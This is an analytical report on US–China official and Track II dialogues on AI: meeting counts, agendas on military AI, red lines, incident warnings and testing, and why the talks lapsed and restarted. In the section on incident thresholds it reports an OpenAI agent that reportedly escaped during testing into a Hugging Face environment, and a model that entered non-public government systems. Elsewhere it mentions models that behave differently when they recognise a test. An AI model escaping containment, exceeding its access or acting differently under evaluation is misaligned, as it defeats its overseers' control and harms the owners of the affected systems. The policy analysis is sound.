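The hardest choice is whether to count New York. The case against is that AI was a small part of a larger negotiation. Xinhua's report on the day's talks, carried by China Daily, had AI in its headline but covered it only in the last of four short paragraphs, in a single sentence: the two teams "also held dialogues on AI-related issues".

Both governments counted the New York session as a dialogue on AI. China's commerce ministry called it one, Global Times reported, and texts from both capitals a few days later referred to the "next" exchange. The proposal for an incident channel also came from that session. On that evidence New York belongs in the count, but including it halves the ratio of unofficial to official dialogues from ten to one to five to one.

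The November round could reduce the ratio further. On 24 November, after the Shenzhen summit had ended, Caixin, a Chinese business news outlet, published a commentary by Gilad Abiri with a photo caption that still described the next dialogue as due that month. The Straits Times, summarising Bessent's speech before the summit, had referred to "a new Shenzhen dialogue" on superintelligence, which would make the summit itself the promised round. If the summit qualifies, or if officials met separately without announcing it, the ratio falls to ten to three.

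#### Wider groups

Adding the four IDAIS meetings brings the unofficial total to fourteen, but including them is hard to defend unless similar official meetings also count. Counting the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Britain would change the February 2024 tally from ten unofficial meetings and no official ones to ten and one. Both governments have since taken part in other international meetings on AI, including at the United Nations, where China was among more than 120 countries that co-sponsored an American resolution on AI in March 2024. It is unclear which of these meetings involved enough direct discussion between Americans and Chinese to compare with an IDAIS meeting, so the strictly bilateral figures are more useful.

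#### AI as one item among several

Of the four rules that count rounds, the one that includes broader agendas narrows the gap most. It adds the eight rounds of the digital economy dialogue and the three of the Track 1.5 dialogue, bringing the unofficial total to 21. But the official total grows proportionally much more, reaching six by August 2026. Those six are Geneva, Biden and Xi's meetings in San Francisco and Lima, Sullivan's talks with Wang Yi, Trump's visit to Beijing, and an April 2024 visit to China by Antony Blinken, then the US secretary of state. Blinken announced there that the coming talks would cover the risks of advanced AI, and China listed the AI dialogue among "Five Points of Consensus" from the visit. New York, Washington and Shenzhen bring the official total to nine.

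By this measure the ratio was 3.5 to 1 in August 2026 and about 2.3 to 1 by early December. American and Chinese leaders discussed AI fairly often, even while their officials held no meetings devoted to it. The figure for February 2024 is less certain, because the National Committee's page does not date the earlier rounds of its digital economy dialogue. The estimate of sixteen assumes that this dialogue met once a year in 2024 and 2025, which would put six rounds before February 2024, and that the Track 1.5 dialogue met in the year it began.

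#### Series instead of rounds

Counting series rather than meetings almost removes the gap. Only two known unofficial series are both bilateral and devoted to AI, and one of them may not be a separate series. The governments have also started two, the dialogue that met in Geneva and the SI Dialogue. Some people would treat these as a single series that stopped and restarted, which would make the count two unofficial series to one official. Concordia's newsletter described the May 2026 agreement as "restarting talks" in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*.

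This rule is the least informative of the five because it gives the Geneva dialogue, which met once and lapsed, the same weight as the Brookings–CISS series, which has had at least nine rounds. It does suggest that the difference lies in keeping a dialogue going, since the two governments were able to start one on AI.

### What nobody can count

Brookings and CISS held nine of the ten rounds between October 2019 and February 2024, before the governments had ever met on AI. The tenth, in Thailand, took place within days of the Geneva session. It is the only round of a bilateral, AI-only series with a known date in the twenty-eight months between Geneva and New York, when officials held no session. The other dated meetings from those months belong to IDAIS, the digital economy dialogue and the Track 1.5 dialogue. Americans and Chinese very probably went on meeting about AI while their governments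 did not, but the evidence is mainly general statements by participants rather than a list of meetings.

The shortage of dates is deliberate. Brookings wrote that both teams had worked "with discretion" from the start, partly so that their governments could gain the confidence to deal with each other directly. These totals omit any series whose participants have never spoken to a journalist or published a report, and a database such as Concordia's can include only dialogues its compilers have heard about.

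Official meetings are easier to count, but that count also has gaps. American and Chinese representatives spent months preparing the San Francisco commitment, and the totals exclude those contacts. Official talks can also be secret, as Kissinger's first trip to Beijing was. Still, both governments have usually wanted credit for talking about AI, and a full session would be hard to hide for long, so the missing meetings are more likely to be unofficial than official. The true ratio of unofficial to official meetings solely about AI is therefore probably higher than the table suggests. If Brookings and CISS kept up their earlier pace, the ratio was about 14 to 1 in August 2026 and 15 to 2 in early December.

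That reasoning does not apply to meetings where AI was one item among several, because nobody knows how many there were on either side. The National Committee also runs unofficial dialogues on healthcare, energy, maritime issues, the economy, and law and human rights. Its economic dialogue has met twice a year since 2010, which would mean about fifteen rounds between the start of 2019 and August 2026. If AI came up at all of them, the unofficial total would rise from 21 to about 36. On the official side, trade negotiators, military officers and embassy staff may have raised AI in meetings whose readouts did not mention it. The true ratio could therefore be higher or lower than 2.3 to 1.

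The count also depends on what qualifies as a dialogue. In July 2026 Concordia held a forum on AI safety at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. The speakers included Alondra Nelson, a former White House science adviser, and Xue Lan, a Tsinghua professor who has advised the Chinese government on AI. Americans and Chinese discussed AI there without representing their governments, but they did so in front of an audience, so the forum does not fit the usual idea of Track II. Brookings and CISS, by contrast, agreed to form working groups on terminology and military scenarios. Any sessions those groups held between rounds would be Track II by any definition, yet the total of nine seems to leave them out.

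Finally, counting meetings ignores their length. The digital economy dialogue lasted four days in October 2025, while Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen and spent only part of it on AI. The unofficial side's lead would be much larger than any of these ratios if it were measured in hours of discussion.

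## What do the two kinds of talks discuss?

The unofficial dialogues have covered more subjects than the official talks, usually in much more detail. Experts have compared military vocabularies, acted out an accident with an AI-enabled weapon, and proposed limits on what developers may build. Since May 2026 officials have focused on misuse by terrorists and other non-state actors, warnings about serious incidents, and testing before release. Experts have also discussed most of these subjects, but neither group has settled the details an agreement would need.

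### Military AI

The Brookings–CISS dialogue, which deals mainly with AI in national security, had held 14 rounds by June 2026, up from nine in April 2024, according to Tsinghua CISS. The new count raises the minimum number of unofficial rounds devoted to AI from ten to 14, or to 15 if the Thailand meeting belonged to a separate series.

The two teams have worked extensively on vocabulary. Tsinghua CISS reported that by February 2023 the Chinese experts had proposed 64 terms for a shared manual and the Americans 42, and that they had reached a "joint interpretation" of 25. A year later, in Munich, they discussed the first six, which included lethality and autonomous weapons systems. According to Brookings, the teams compared definitions that their governments' agencies had already published and planned two parallel glossaries, one by each team. They did not try to write common definitions.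 A "joint interpretation" therefore probably means that each side knows how the other uses a term, not that both use it the same way. That is still useful, because a promise about "autonomous weapons" does little if the two armies have different weapons in mind.

The teams also agreed that AI-enabled weapons should respect the principles of distinction, which forbids attacks on civilians, and proportionality, which forbids attacks whose expected harm to civilians is excessive relative to the military gain. They agreed that these weapons should operate under "appropriate" human oversight or control, and that humans must make the final decision to use nuclear weapons. Distinction and proportionality already apply to every other weapon under international law, so the experts were confirming that AI creates no exception.

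Colin Kahl, a former US undersecretary of defence, told a Brookings (2025) event that he had led the American delegation for a couple of years. Writing with other participants, he made more specific proposals. Both governments would promise not to use AI to interfere with each other's nuclear command and communications. They would also exchange their principles for testing military AI and documents describing the process, but not the code.

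### An invented accident, step by step

Participants in the series that met in Thailand once acted out an incident in which a weapon hit a plane and killed its pilot. The organisers called the two countries Green-Land and Blue-Land to avoid naming the United States and China. Part of the exercise was to prove that the attack was unintended and resulted from an algorithm's mistake. A former official who took part told DefenseScoop that the players quickly saw that, in such a tense relationship, "nobody's going to believe either side".

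A model from the Brookings–CISS dialogue helps to show why. Sisson, in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, divides an AI-powered military crisis into four phases:

1. **Initiation.** Something goes wrong inside the weapon's software, or a government uses the weapon in a provocative way. Sisson lists three kinds of technical failure: an error that engineers can identify, an error that they cannot, and a signal distorted by natural causes. In the exercise, the algorithm failed.
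2. **Action.** The weapon strikes the plane. This is the first thing the other country can observe.
3. **Effect.** The pilot dies.
4. **Response.** The pilot's government can try to limit the damage, fight back or retaliate later. If it responds with AI-enabled weapons of its own, a second failure may make the crisis worse.

The victim's government sees the second and third phases but not the first, so a deliberate attack would look the same to it. Several of Kahl's proposals address this problem. If the two militaries agreed on a list of failure types and exchanged testing practices in advance, they would have some basis for judging a claim of malfunction. Each military would follow standard procedures for reporting the unintended effects of an AI-enabled system. Agreed checks on text and voice messages would guard against faked calls during the crisis. Sun Chenghao, the CISS researcher,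 wants crisis channels to include technical means of telling a genuine failure from a hostile act.

This last idea is the most ambitious and probably the hardest to carry out. To prove that its software had failed, a military might have to show an adversary how the software worked. Kahl describes a related obstacle to verifying any agreement. Software with military uses can run on civilian networks, and an observer cannot easily tell a drone that uses AI from one that doesn't. Inspections thorough enough to find out could expose weaknesses or help spies.

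Sisson also asks which failures the governments should address first. The usual method is to rank them by risk, or probability times seriousness, but there is no widely accepted way to estimate the probability of an AI-powered military crisis. Governments could instead count the scenarios they can foresee for each type of system, although they would miss some. They could also start with the systems closest to deployment, but they would have to predict how fast products will develop. Sisson finds no reason to trust one method more than the others. Sun would start with mature systems and monitor the rest.

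### Frontier AI and the proposed red lines

Unofficial work on frontier AI starts instead from the danger that a developer could lose control of a system or that criminals could use it to cause mass harm. The fullest proposals come from IDAIS, a dialogue among scientists from the United States, China and several other countries.

Its first statement, from 2023, asked leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) also quotes its recommendation that governments define red lines and require the immediate shutdown of any system that crosses them, "including all copies". Developers of the most advanced models would have to convince regulators that their systems would not cross these lines, both during training and before deployment.

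The Beijing meeting of March 2024 specified what the lines should be. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* lists five, and describes the list as incomplete:

- A system should not copy or improve itself without human approval and help.
- It should not take actions that unduly increase its own power.
- It should not substantially help anyone to design weapons of mass destruction.
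- It should not be able to carry out seriously harmful cyberattacks on its own.
- It should not be able to mislead its developers or regulators consistently about whether it could cross any of the other lines.

The rule against deception matters most for enforcement, because a developer cannot show that a model is safe unless the model behaves the same way in tests as it does in use.

In Venice in September 2024, the group discussed the institutions that would apply these rules. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* proposed that developers show their national authorities that their systems would not cross the lines. An international body would co-ordinate those authorities, and could later set standards for verifying that each country was enforcing the rules. Countries could make access to their markets conditional on compliance. *Scientists Call for Global AI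 Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024) reports that the scientists also wanted emergency preparedness agreements, under which national authorities would commit to registering models. The Shanghai meeting of July 2025 concentrated on misalignment, in which systems pursue goals their makers did not intend, according to IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*.

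IDAIS's proposals are much more demanding than anything the two governments have discussed in public. No official text from either session mentions mandatory shutdown, and the United States and China have not agreed to let an international body verify their domestic enforcement.

### The official agendas

According to Sun's summary for Tsinghua CISS, the Geneva session of May 2024 covered the risks of AI technologies, global governance and "issues of mutual concern". The governments' readouts show how differently they understood the last of these. One of Washington's concerns was Chinese misuse of AI, while one of Beijing's was US restrictions on Chinese companies, which it saw as an effort to stop China from developing AI.

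The agenda was narrower when talks resumed, starting with the protocol on non-state actors that Bessent announced in May 2026. *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026) reports that Bessent thought Beijing was interested in guardrails because the United States was ahead. Misuse by non-state actors is a convenient subject for rivals because neither has to accuse the other.

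Before the September session in New York, Nikkei reported that the Americans intended to raise AI-directed cyberattacks and the misuse of agentic systems, which carry out long tasks with little supervision. Stanciuc noted that they also planned to ask laboratories in both countries to share information about threats. The resulting public proposal was for incident warnings. Chip export controls, the subject Beijing has most consistently wanted to reopen, were not up for discussion.

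The Americans gave more details than the Chinese about the exchange due in November. ChinaTechNews.com reported that Bessent named testing before release and keeping human judgement "firmly in command" as subjects. China's public summary did not list them, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). It is also unclear how far the White House wants to go on testing, because Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails that might make the United States lose its lead.

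*中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to Chinese state television, gave a fuller account of Chinese aims. Citing people on the Chinese side of the negotiations, it said the governments planned to discuss specific problems in November and identified three possible directions. The first was a common way to classify and grade risks, including a definition of a "major" risk. The second was rules for reporting incidents, with deadlines and consequences for governments that fail to report. The third was to place AI governance in a wider framework in which China participates fully and more countries are heard. The commentary is not an official agenda, but consequences for failing to report would go well beyond the line of communication Bessent described.

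### Xiao Qian's proposal

On 3 September 2026, less than three weeks before the New York session, Xiao Qian published her own agenda for the official talks. Xiao is deputy director of CISS and a member of its dialogue with Brookings. She wrote that Beijing had not yet publicly set out clear objectives, which left the United States to shape much of the discussion. Her agenda follows the three categories of risk in the International AI Safety Report, a review led by Yoshua Bengio.

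She would start with misuse by non-state actors. The governments could name kinds of critical infrastructure that deserve protection and draw up voluntary "negative lists" of unacceptable AI-enabled cyber activities. They could also make their systems for labelling AI-generated content compatible. To address malfunctions, a joint technical group would meet regularly to compare evaluation methods, expectations for pre-release testing, and ways of reporting incidents. Her last category, systemic risks, includes the effects of AI on children, jobs and education. She considers this perhaps the least politically sensitive category and therefore the easiest place for the governments to show goodwill.

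Xiao proposes that the relevant agencies begin planning for incidents by naming emergency contact points, a more modest step than a hotline. Her reason is that companies and universities hold much of the expertise on frontier AI, while governments hold the authority to act in a crisis. A contact point would tell each government whom to call but would not by itself ensure that the person who answered understood the problem.

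### What the two countries' own documents have in common

Agendas show what negotiators are willing to raise, but not whether their countries think about a subject in the same way. In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tried to find out by comparing documents that each country had written mainly for its own use. In April 2024 they collected 44 documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American, including regulations, technical standards, corporate white papers and the papers that companies publish with new models. They left out international declarations, in which governments address foreigners.

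Researchers read the documents line by line in the original languages and marked 430 passages, 241 Chinese and 189 American, by the risk or policy they discussed. Two authors then independently judged how far the countries agreed on each subject and resolved their own disagreements through discussion. They rated overlap "strong" when most or all of the material agreed, "moderate" when there was some agreement but with important differences, and "weak" when most of the evidence pointed to different understandings or emphases.

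| Overlap | Risks | Approaches to governance |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Limited transparency for users; poor reliability | Using AI to improve safety; consulting different groups |
| Moderate | Lack of robustness; bias; lack of interpretability; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | External audits; licensing and registration; watermarking; model evaluations; adversarial testing |
| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure of information; controls on inputs; liability; pilots and testbeds |

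The moderate results can hide large differences. For example, both countries' documents mention the danger that AI could help someone make chemical weapons. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI judged this danger by how much a model adds to what a person could already find online. A benchmark from a Chinese state-linked research institute grouped hazardous chemicals with gambling and pornography under "content security". A model could pass a content test by refusing forbidden questions and still help a user who asked about the same process in innocent-looking steps. Two governments that agreed to "test for chemical risks" might therefore run quite different tests.

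Some of the findings may be out of date. Of the 189 American passages, 161 came from executive-branch documents, and many of those came from Biden's order, which the new administration rescinded before the study appeared. The study acknowledges this. Xiao notes that in June 2026 the Trump administration issued an executive order and a memorandum on AI security that again emphasise evaluating frontier models. American interest in testing has therefore outlasted Biden's order, though other areas of overlap may not have.

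The two governments are concentrating on subjects where their agreement is only moderate or weak. Neither has made user transparency or reliability, where they agree most, a priority in the 2026 talks, probably because each can regulate these at home. Siddiqui and colleagues recommended leaving reliability to technical standards bodies. For the official dialogue, they suggested evaluations of capabilities relevant to national security and ways to keep models from non-state actors. Agreement on both is moderate, and both reached the American agenda in 2026. Agreement is weaker on disclosure by companies, which the incident channel needs before governments can exchange information. It is also weak on controls on inputs, which include chip export controls.

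### The two agendas compared

The table sets the known agendas side by side. Officials may have discussed more in private than either government has announced.

| Subject | Unofficial dialogues | Official talks | Still unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Humans make the final decision; no AI interference with nuclear command | Human control over decisions on use (Lima, 2024) | Software that warns or advises |
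| Other weapons | Human oversight, testing, crisis scenarios | Human involvement, according to Bessent (2026) | What the human must do |
| Misuse by non-state actors | Cyberattacks, biological weapons, fraud | American proposal for a protocol (May 2026) | Which models, and what each government would do |
| Incident warnings | Contact points, reporting procedures | Channel agreed in principle (September 2026) | Threshold, deadline, staff |
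| Testing before release | Proof that a model will not cross red lines | Expected by the Americans in November 2026 | What to test and who checks |
| Mandatory shutdown | Proposed by IDAIS | No public sign | Everything |
| Shared vocabulary | Parallel glossaries | Risk grades raised on the Chinese side | Definition of a major risk |
| Jobs, children and education | Proposed by Chinese experts | No public sign | Whether to include them |
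| Chips and export controls | Semiconductors in the digital economy dialogue | Chinese complaint in Geneva; excluded in New York | Whether to discuss them at all |

Detailed work on military AI remains mostly unofficial. In June 2026, Sun advised the US and Chinese governments to build on principles they already share and not to rush into substantive military dialogue or technical co-operation. Both governments also declined to join an international declaration on responsible military AI, according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*.

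Experts disagree about how much to ask for on testing. Caixin's commentator Gilad Abiri argued on 24 November that the talks should next take up what developers must do before they release a system. At a Brookings event in October, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment suggested technical exchanges that would require no binding limits, such as on how to test models that behave differently when they recognise a test. James Lewis, who has negotiated with China, thought arms control was the wrong framework for now because the two sides see the risks differently and lack the data to negotiate. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) reported both Sheehan's and Lewis's views. These suggestions are more cautious than what IDAIS wants and closer to what officials have been willing to discuss.

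#### What counts as an incident

Two recent cases show how much the threshold for a warning matters. Xiao describes one in which an OpenAI agent reportedly escaped during testing into an environment belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai helped contain it. In the other, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government statistics service. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records, EconoTimes reported.

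Xiao's proposal covers "unexpected frontier model behavior", so both cases would probably qualify. Bessent's original proposal covered only national security events, and an American official could reasonably decide that neither case qualified. Kyle Chan of Brookings would avoid this problem at first through "selective sharing", in which the governments would exchange limited information about worrying incidents, some of it already public, and leave detailed disclosure rules for later. This would be easier to start, but it wouldn't require either side to report anything.

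#### What human control requires

Nearly everyone in these talks supports human control, but not all mean the same thing by it. Engineers distinguish a human "in the loop", who must approve an action before the system takes it, from a human "on the loop", who supervises and can intervene. With a human "out of the loop", the system acts alone.

Writing alongside Sisson, Sun would accept either of the first two for nuclear command and for identifying targets in lethal operations. He would let some surveillance and logistics systems run alone. But he warns that the human often has little real chance to intervene, and says governments should be able to show that the control is genuine. Kahl asks for a stricter rule in a narrower setting. A person would have to authorise any use of weapons during peacetime encounters between the two militaries, such as air intercepts.

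In the Green-Land exercise, Kahl's rule would have kept the weapon from firing until an officer approved the shot, whereas a supervised system could have fired unless an officer noticed the mistake in time. Bessent's phrase, that a human should be "involved", covers both arrangements.

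## Why has it been easier to meet unofficially?

Unofficial meetings have been easier to arrange because they need only two willing hosts, some money and, if held in China, government permission. An official meeting needs both leaders' approval, bureaucracies that can decide whom to send, and enough support at home to survive criticism. These differences lead to several explanations for the gap, which make different predictions.

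| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Official talks commit a government and cost it support at home | Governments talk once AI risk becomes respectable politics |
| Each government links AI to other disputes, above all export controls | Talks stop when restrictions tighten and resume when they ease |
| Only leaders can approve official talks | Sessions cluster around summits and lapse after elections |
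| No agency owns the subject | Talks start late, with the wrong people, and don't last |
| Companies and universities hold the expertise | Unofficial meetings are more technical than official ones |
| Institutes and funders want to hold meetings | Unofficial meetings continue whatever the governments do |

### Commitment and political cost

R. David Edelman, a former US official who takes part in the Brookings–CISS dialogue, said in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) that governments have "total deniability" over what comes out of Track II. They can adopt an idea or ignore it. Samm Sacks, a specialist in Chinese technology at Johns Hopkins University, said in NPR's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026) that participants speak more candidly because they don't have to reach a consensus that would become public. Sacks had joined several Track II discussions on AI in Shanghai and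 Beijing that summer, while officials were still preparing their own session.

An American official who proposed formal talks had much more to lose. Aalok Mehta, who directs an AI centre at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, said in May 2026 that there was "almost no support" among US policymakers for formal discussions with China on governing AI. Many of them believed that the first country to build the most powerful systems would win everything (Los Angeles Times, *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, 2026). Vice President JD Vance and other senior officials had also mocked AI safety early in Trump's term (ChinaTalk, *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*), so they could hardly have sent a delegation to discuss it soon afterwards.

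Official talks seem to have become less politically risky in the United States once Trump favoured them. James Lankford, a Republican senator from Oklahoma, told the news outlet Semafor that he supported the administration's approach and wanted "some kind of international agreement". China has no comparable public debate, so it is hard to judge how risky official talks are for Xi at home.

### Export controls and the quarrel over motives

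Four people who attended the Geneva session in May 2024 told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese team treated American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and quickly turned to export controls. Singer (2026) writes in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* that the American experts came to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese diplomats came to get the controls lifted. Washington rejected any "chips for safety" deal, in which it would relax controls in return for Chinese safety commitments, and Singer thinks it should reject such a deal again.

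Ryan Hass, a former US official who takes part in the Brookings–CISS dialogue, called the Geneva session "shambolic" and blamed poor preparation. Better preparation would have revealed the disagreement over chips sooner, but probably would not have resolved it.

Linking talks to other disputes does less damage to unofficial talks because scholars cannot lift export controls. Disputes over Taiwan have also disrupted official talks more than unofficial ones. China cut off military talks after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited the island in 2022. Sarah Beran, then the top China official on Biden's National Security Council, told NPR that Track II meetings continued during that break. China also suspended official nuclear talks in 2024.

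#### The American case against official talks

American sceptics draw mainly on experience. In Axios' *Trump's China trip revives debate on global AI guardrails*, Melanie Hart, a former State Department official, said that Beijing had used AI safety meetings under Biden primarily to gather information about the United States, and had often sent diplomats without technical expertise. She still favours engagement, but would judge China's seriousness by whether it sends technical experts.

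The Los Angeles Times described a long-running pattern in which China wins concessions by presenting itself as the weaker party, and the US later regrets the deal. It cited China's entry to the World Trade Organization and the Obama administration's cybersecurity negotiations with China. Even at Anthropic, an American AI company that supports diplomacy with China, some people feared that Beijing would use talks to constrain American developers just as they neared a breakthrough.

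Another objection is that the two sides would be bargaining over different kinds of safety. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), an account of a visit to the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July, reports that Chinese regulators still concentrated on controlling information. An agreement on "safety" might therefore make censorship look respectable. Sceptics also argue that China is offering to give up little, while removing Chinese companies from American blacklists would give those companies real capability in exchange for goodwill. Graylin thinks the sceptics are right about China's motives but wrong to reject every deal, because a limited one could still give Washington something to verify.

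Jeannette Chu, a former export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing, says talks are worth holding even for their own sake because they show Americans where Chinese AI is going and where it is failing (Chow 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). Hart complained when China used talks to gather information in much the same way. Information-gathering is a good reason to avoid talks only if the other side learns more than it reveals. That may well have happened in Geneva, where American specialists faced diplomats who had few technical secrets to give away.

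#### The Chinese complaint

Chinese critics argue that Washington asks for help with safety while trying to hold back China's AI industry. Sun Chenghao, the CISS researcher, said China hoped the United States would distinguish governance from "technological containment", according to Republic World's *Trump–Xi Summit Puts AI Rivalry in Spotlight Amid Mythos Model Shockwaves*. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials naturally regard any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap". Thorbecke (2026) reported in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* that Yuyuan Tantian, the account linked to state television, warned shortly before the New York session in September 2026 that safety talks could become another attempt at containment.

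Xiao objects to the timing of American measures as well as their content. After the Chinese company Moonshot AI released its Kimi K3 model in July, Bessent suggested sanctions on Chinese AI companies, although he was about to lead the American side of the dialogue. She wants governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a session.

In Shanghai, people most often asked Graylin for Chinese companies to be removed from sanctions and export control lists. Several also told him that shortages of computing power leave laboratories with less for safety testing, and doubted that the United States would honour an agreement. The doubt is understandable, since the Geneva dialogue lapsed under a new president. The argument about testing is weaker. Graylin also found that Chinese laboratories generally treat safety as a compliance matter, so they might well use extra chips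 to train stronger models.

### Why an agreed dialogue can stall

Even when both leaders want talks, their governments may struggle to hold them. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, written in mid-2026, attributes this to an "expertise-authority gap", in which the people who know how to test frontier AI usually lack the power to make decisions and those who have that power cannot evaluate a model. Effective talks would need to combine technical evaluation, national security, industrial policy, diplomacy and political approval, and no agency in either government covers all of them.

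The briefing's account suggests five points at which a dialogue can get stuck:

1. **The leaders agree.** Beijing formally announced the dialogue before Washington did, so the two bureaucracies began with different instructions.
2. **Each government chooses a lead.** The American lead went to the Treasury because the dialogue grew out of trade negotiations that Bessent was already running. His department has a small staff for the job and little history in AI. China's foreign ministry can represent the country abroad, but it cannot direct the ministries and security services that control AI policy.
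3. **The leads look for people who can judge a model.** The Americans have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. Its nearest Chinese counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, is a network. Some of its members test models, but the association does not.
4. **The teams decide which risk they are discussing.** In June 2026 Trump ordered a system of voluntary tests before release, aimed mainly at cyberattack capabilities. The benchmark is classified, so American officials cannot easily compare it with a Chinese one. Chinese researchers argue that a proper evaluation requires access to the model, which officials in Washington can take as a request for sensitive technology.
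5. **Someone carries out the result.** The negotiators have to persuade intelligence agencies, armed forces and companies that may not have attended. American negotiators may also lose their jobs after the next election.

The table lists the main bodies involved in each country, with the strengths and gaps that the briefing identifies.

| Body | What it has | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| US Treasury | Access to Trump; control of the trade talks | AI specialists; a traditional role in AI policy |
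| CAISI | The US government's largest pool of model-testing expertise | Power to require a test or block a release |
| National Security Agency | Cyber expertise and great influence | An obvious place in early diplomacy, as an intelligence agency |
| Office of the National Cyber Director | Authority to co-ordinate cyber policy | A remit that extends to biology or loss of control |
| US Energy Department | Classified testing of Anthropic's models for nuclear risks since April 2024 | A settled role in a system built around cyber risks |
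| State Department arms control bureau | Experience with escalation and deterrence | A good fit with commercial decisions about releasing models |
| Chinese foreign ministry | The right to represent China in international AI talks | Technical capacity, budget and rank |
| Chinese commerce ministry | Export controls and other trade tools | Independence in sensitive cases |
| Cyberspace Administration of China | Registration and security checks for generative AI services | A specialist mandate for frontier risks |
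| National Development and Reform Commission | Influence over investment and computing infrastructure | Technical expertise in model safety |
| Chinese security ministries | Cyber and intelligence expertise; enforcement powers | A visible diplomatic role |

CAISI is a particularly awkward diplomatic partner. In April 2026 the White House forced out its new head, Collin Burns, after four days because he had worked at Anthropic. In June, officials reportedly told the centre to pause publishing its model evaluations. Chinese officials could not be sure that the people they met would still be in charge at the next session.

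China has a similar problem with the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which trains advanced models and may be the country's most capable evaluator. Paul Triolo, writing with Graylin and colleagues, found little public evidence that the laboratory could require Chinese companies to hand over their models before release. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence is another strong candidate for a technical partner, but it has been on the US Entity List, an export blacklist, since 2025, so American officials would find it difficult to accept it in that role.

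### Experts and hosts outside government

Organisers of an unofficial meeting can invite the experts directly. Edelman pointed out that AI, unlike nuclear weapons, is largely a private-sector invention, and that serving officials have no time to hold "100-hour dialogues" or write long studies. Yet most participants in the dialogues Concordia AI counted in 2024 were foreign policy or military specialists, so easier access to engineers cannot be the main reason those dialogues met so often. Such access probably matters more for IDAIS, the scientists' dialogue.

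Governments can also bring in outside expertise if they make the effort. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google and xAI have agreed to let CAISI evaluate advanced models. It is harder to decide which company employees may speak to Chinese officials and how much they may reveal.

The hosts' own interests also help explain why unofficial dialogues meet regularly. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations has organised exchanges since the ping-pong diplomacy of 1972, and Singer convenes Track II dialogues as part of his work at the Carnegie Endowment. Scott Kennedy, who takes part in a CSIS dialogue on economics that includes AI, told NPR that each side learns the other's red lines and how the other side makes decisions. A policy institute can use that knowledge in its research even if the governments ignore it. The funders' motives are less clear, since knowing which foundation paid for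 a dialogue doesn't explain why it did.

### Testing the explanations against the lapse

Sullivan and Wang Yi agreed in August 2024 to hold a second round. Biden had almost five months left in office, but the round never took place. Sullivan says he advised Trump's incoming team to continue the dialogue but found them uninterested.

The political explanation fits 2025 well, because the Trump administration dismissed AI safety and had no reason to use political capital to discuss it with China. It fits the last months of 2024 less well, because Biden's officials still wanted to talk. The election may have made Beijing reluctant to resume talks with a departing government, but there is no direct evidence that this was the reason.

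The Asia Society briefing argues that the Geneva dialogue failed to survive the change of president primarily because diplomats and National Security Council officials ran it, without an institution that had technical capacity and authority over frontier models. The US AI Safety Institute offers some support for this, since it had technical staff and survived the transition, becoming CAISI. But it is harder to abolish a domestic agency than to cancel a meeting, and Sullivan, who handled the handover, describes the end of the dialogue as the new team's decision. Better staffing might have made that decision harder, but it probably would not have prevented it.

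Export controls on chips explain why Geneva achieved so little, but not why all official contact on AI would stop. The controls were still in force in November 2024, when Biden and Xi agreed in Lima on human control over nuclear weapons, a narrow issue that neither wanted to trade away.

### Mythos and the restart

In April 2026, Anthropic released Mythos, a model with unprecedented cyberattack abilities. The company said it had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities in operating systems and other software, and banks and governments hurried to strengthen their defences. After meeting the heads of large American banks, Bessent urged others in the administration to have the government review future models before release. Chinese organisations had no early access to Mythos, and Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department under Biden, said that many Chinese technologists were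 impressed "to the point of despair".

Mythos became a diplomatic issue within weeks. American officials told the Los Angeles Times that alarm over it in both capitals had led to quiet discussions before Trump's visit to Beijing. On 7 May, a reporter asked China's foreign ministry about possible AI talks, and the ministry gave a non-committal answer. Even so, Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* noted that the question put AI back on the public bilateral agenda for the first time since Geneva. The following week, Trump and Xi agreed to start a dialogue.

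Officials themselves gave Mythos as a reason, so the case for it as a cause rests on more than timing. In January, *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (Sullivan, 2026) called for the two countries to engage on AI, but the administration showed no public sign of acting on that advice until after Mythos appeared.

Besides Mythos, the wider US–China relationship had also changed. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* describes it as recovering from its lowest point in about half a century. The two governments had a truce to protect, and Washington had adopted the language of "strategic stability" in February, two months before Mythos. The administration had also eased some controls on advanced chip exports. The improvement in relations probably made a productive summit possible, while Mythos put AI safety on its agenda. The order of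 events doesn't show whether either would have been enough alone.

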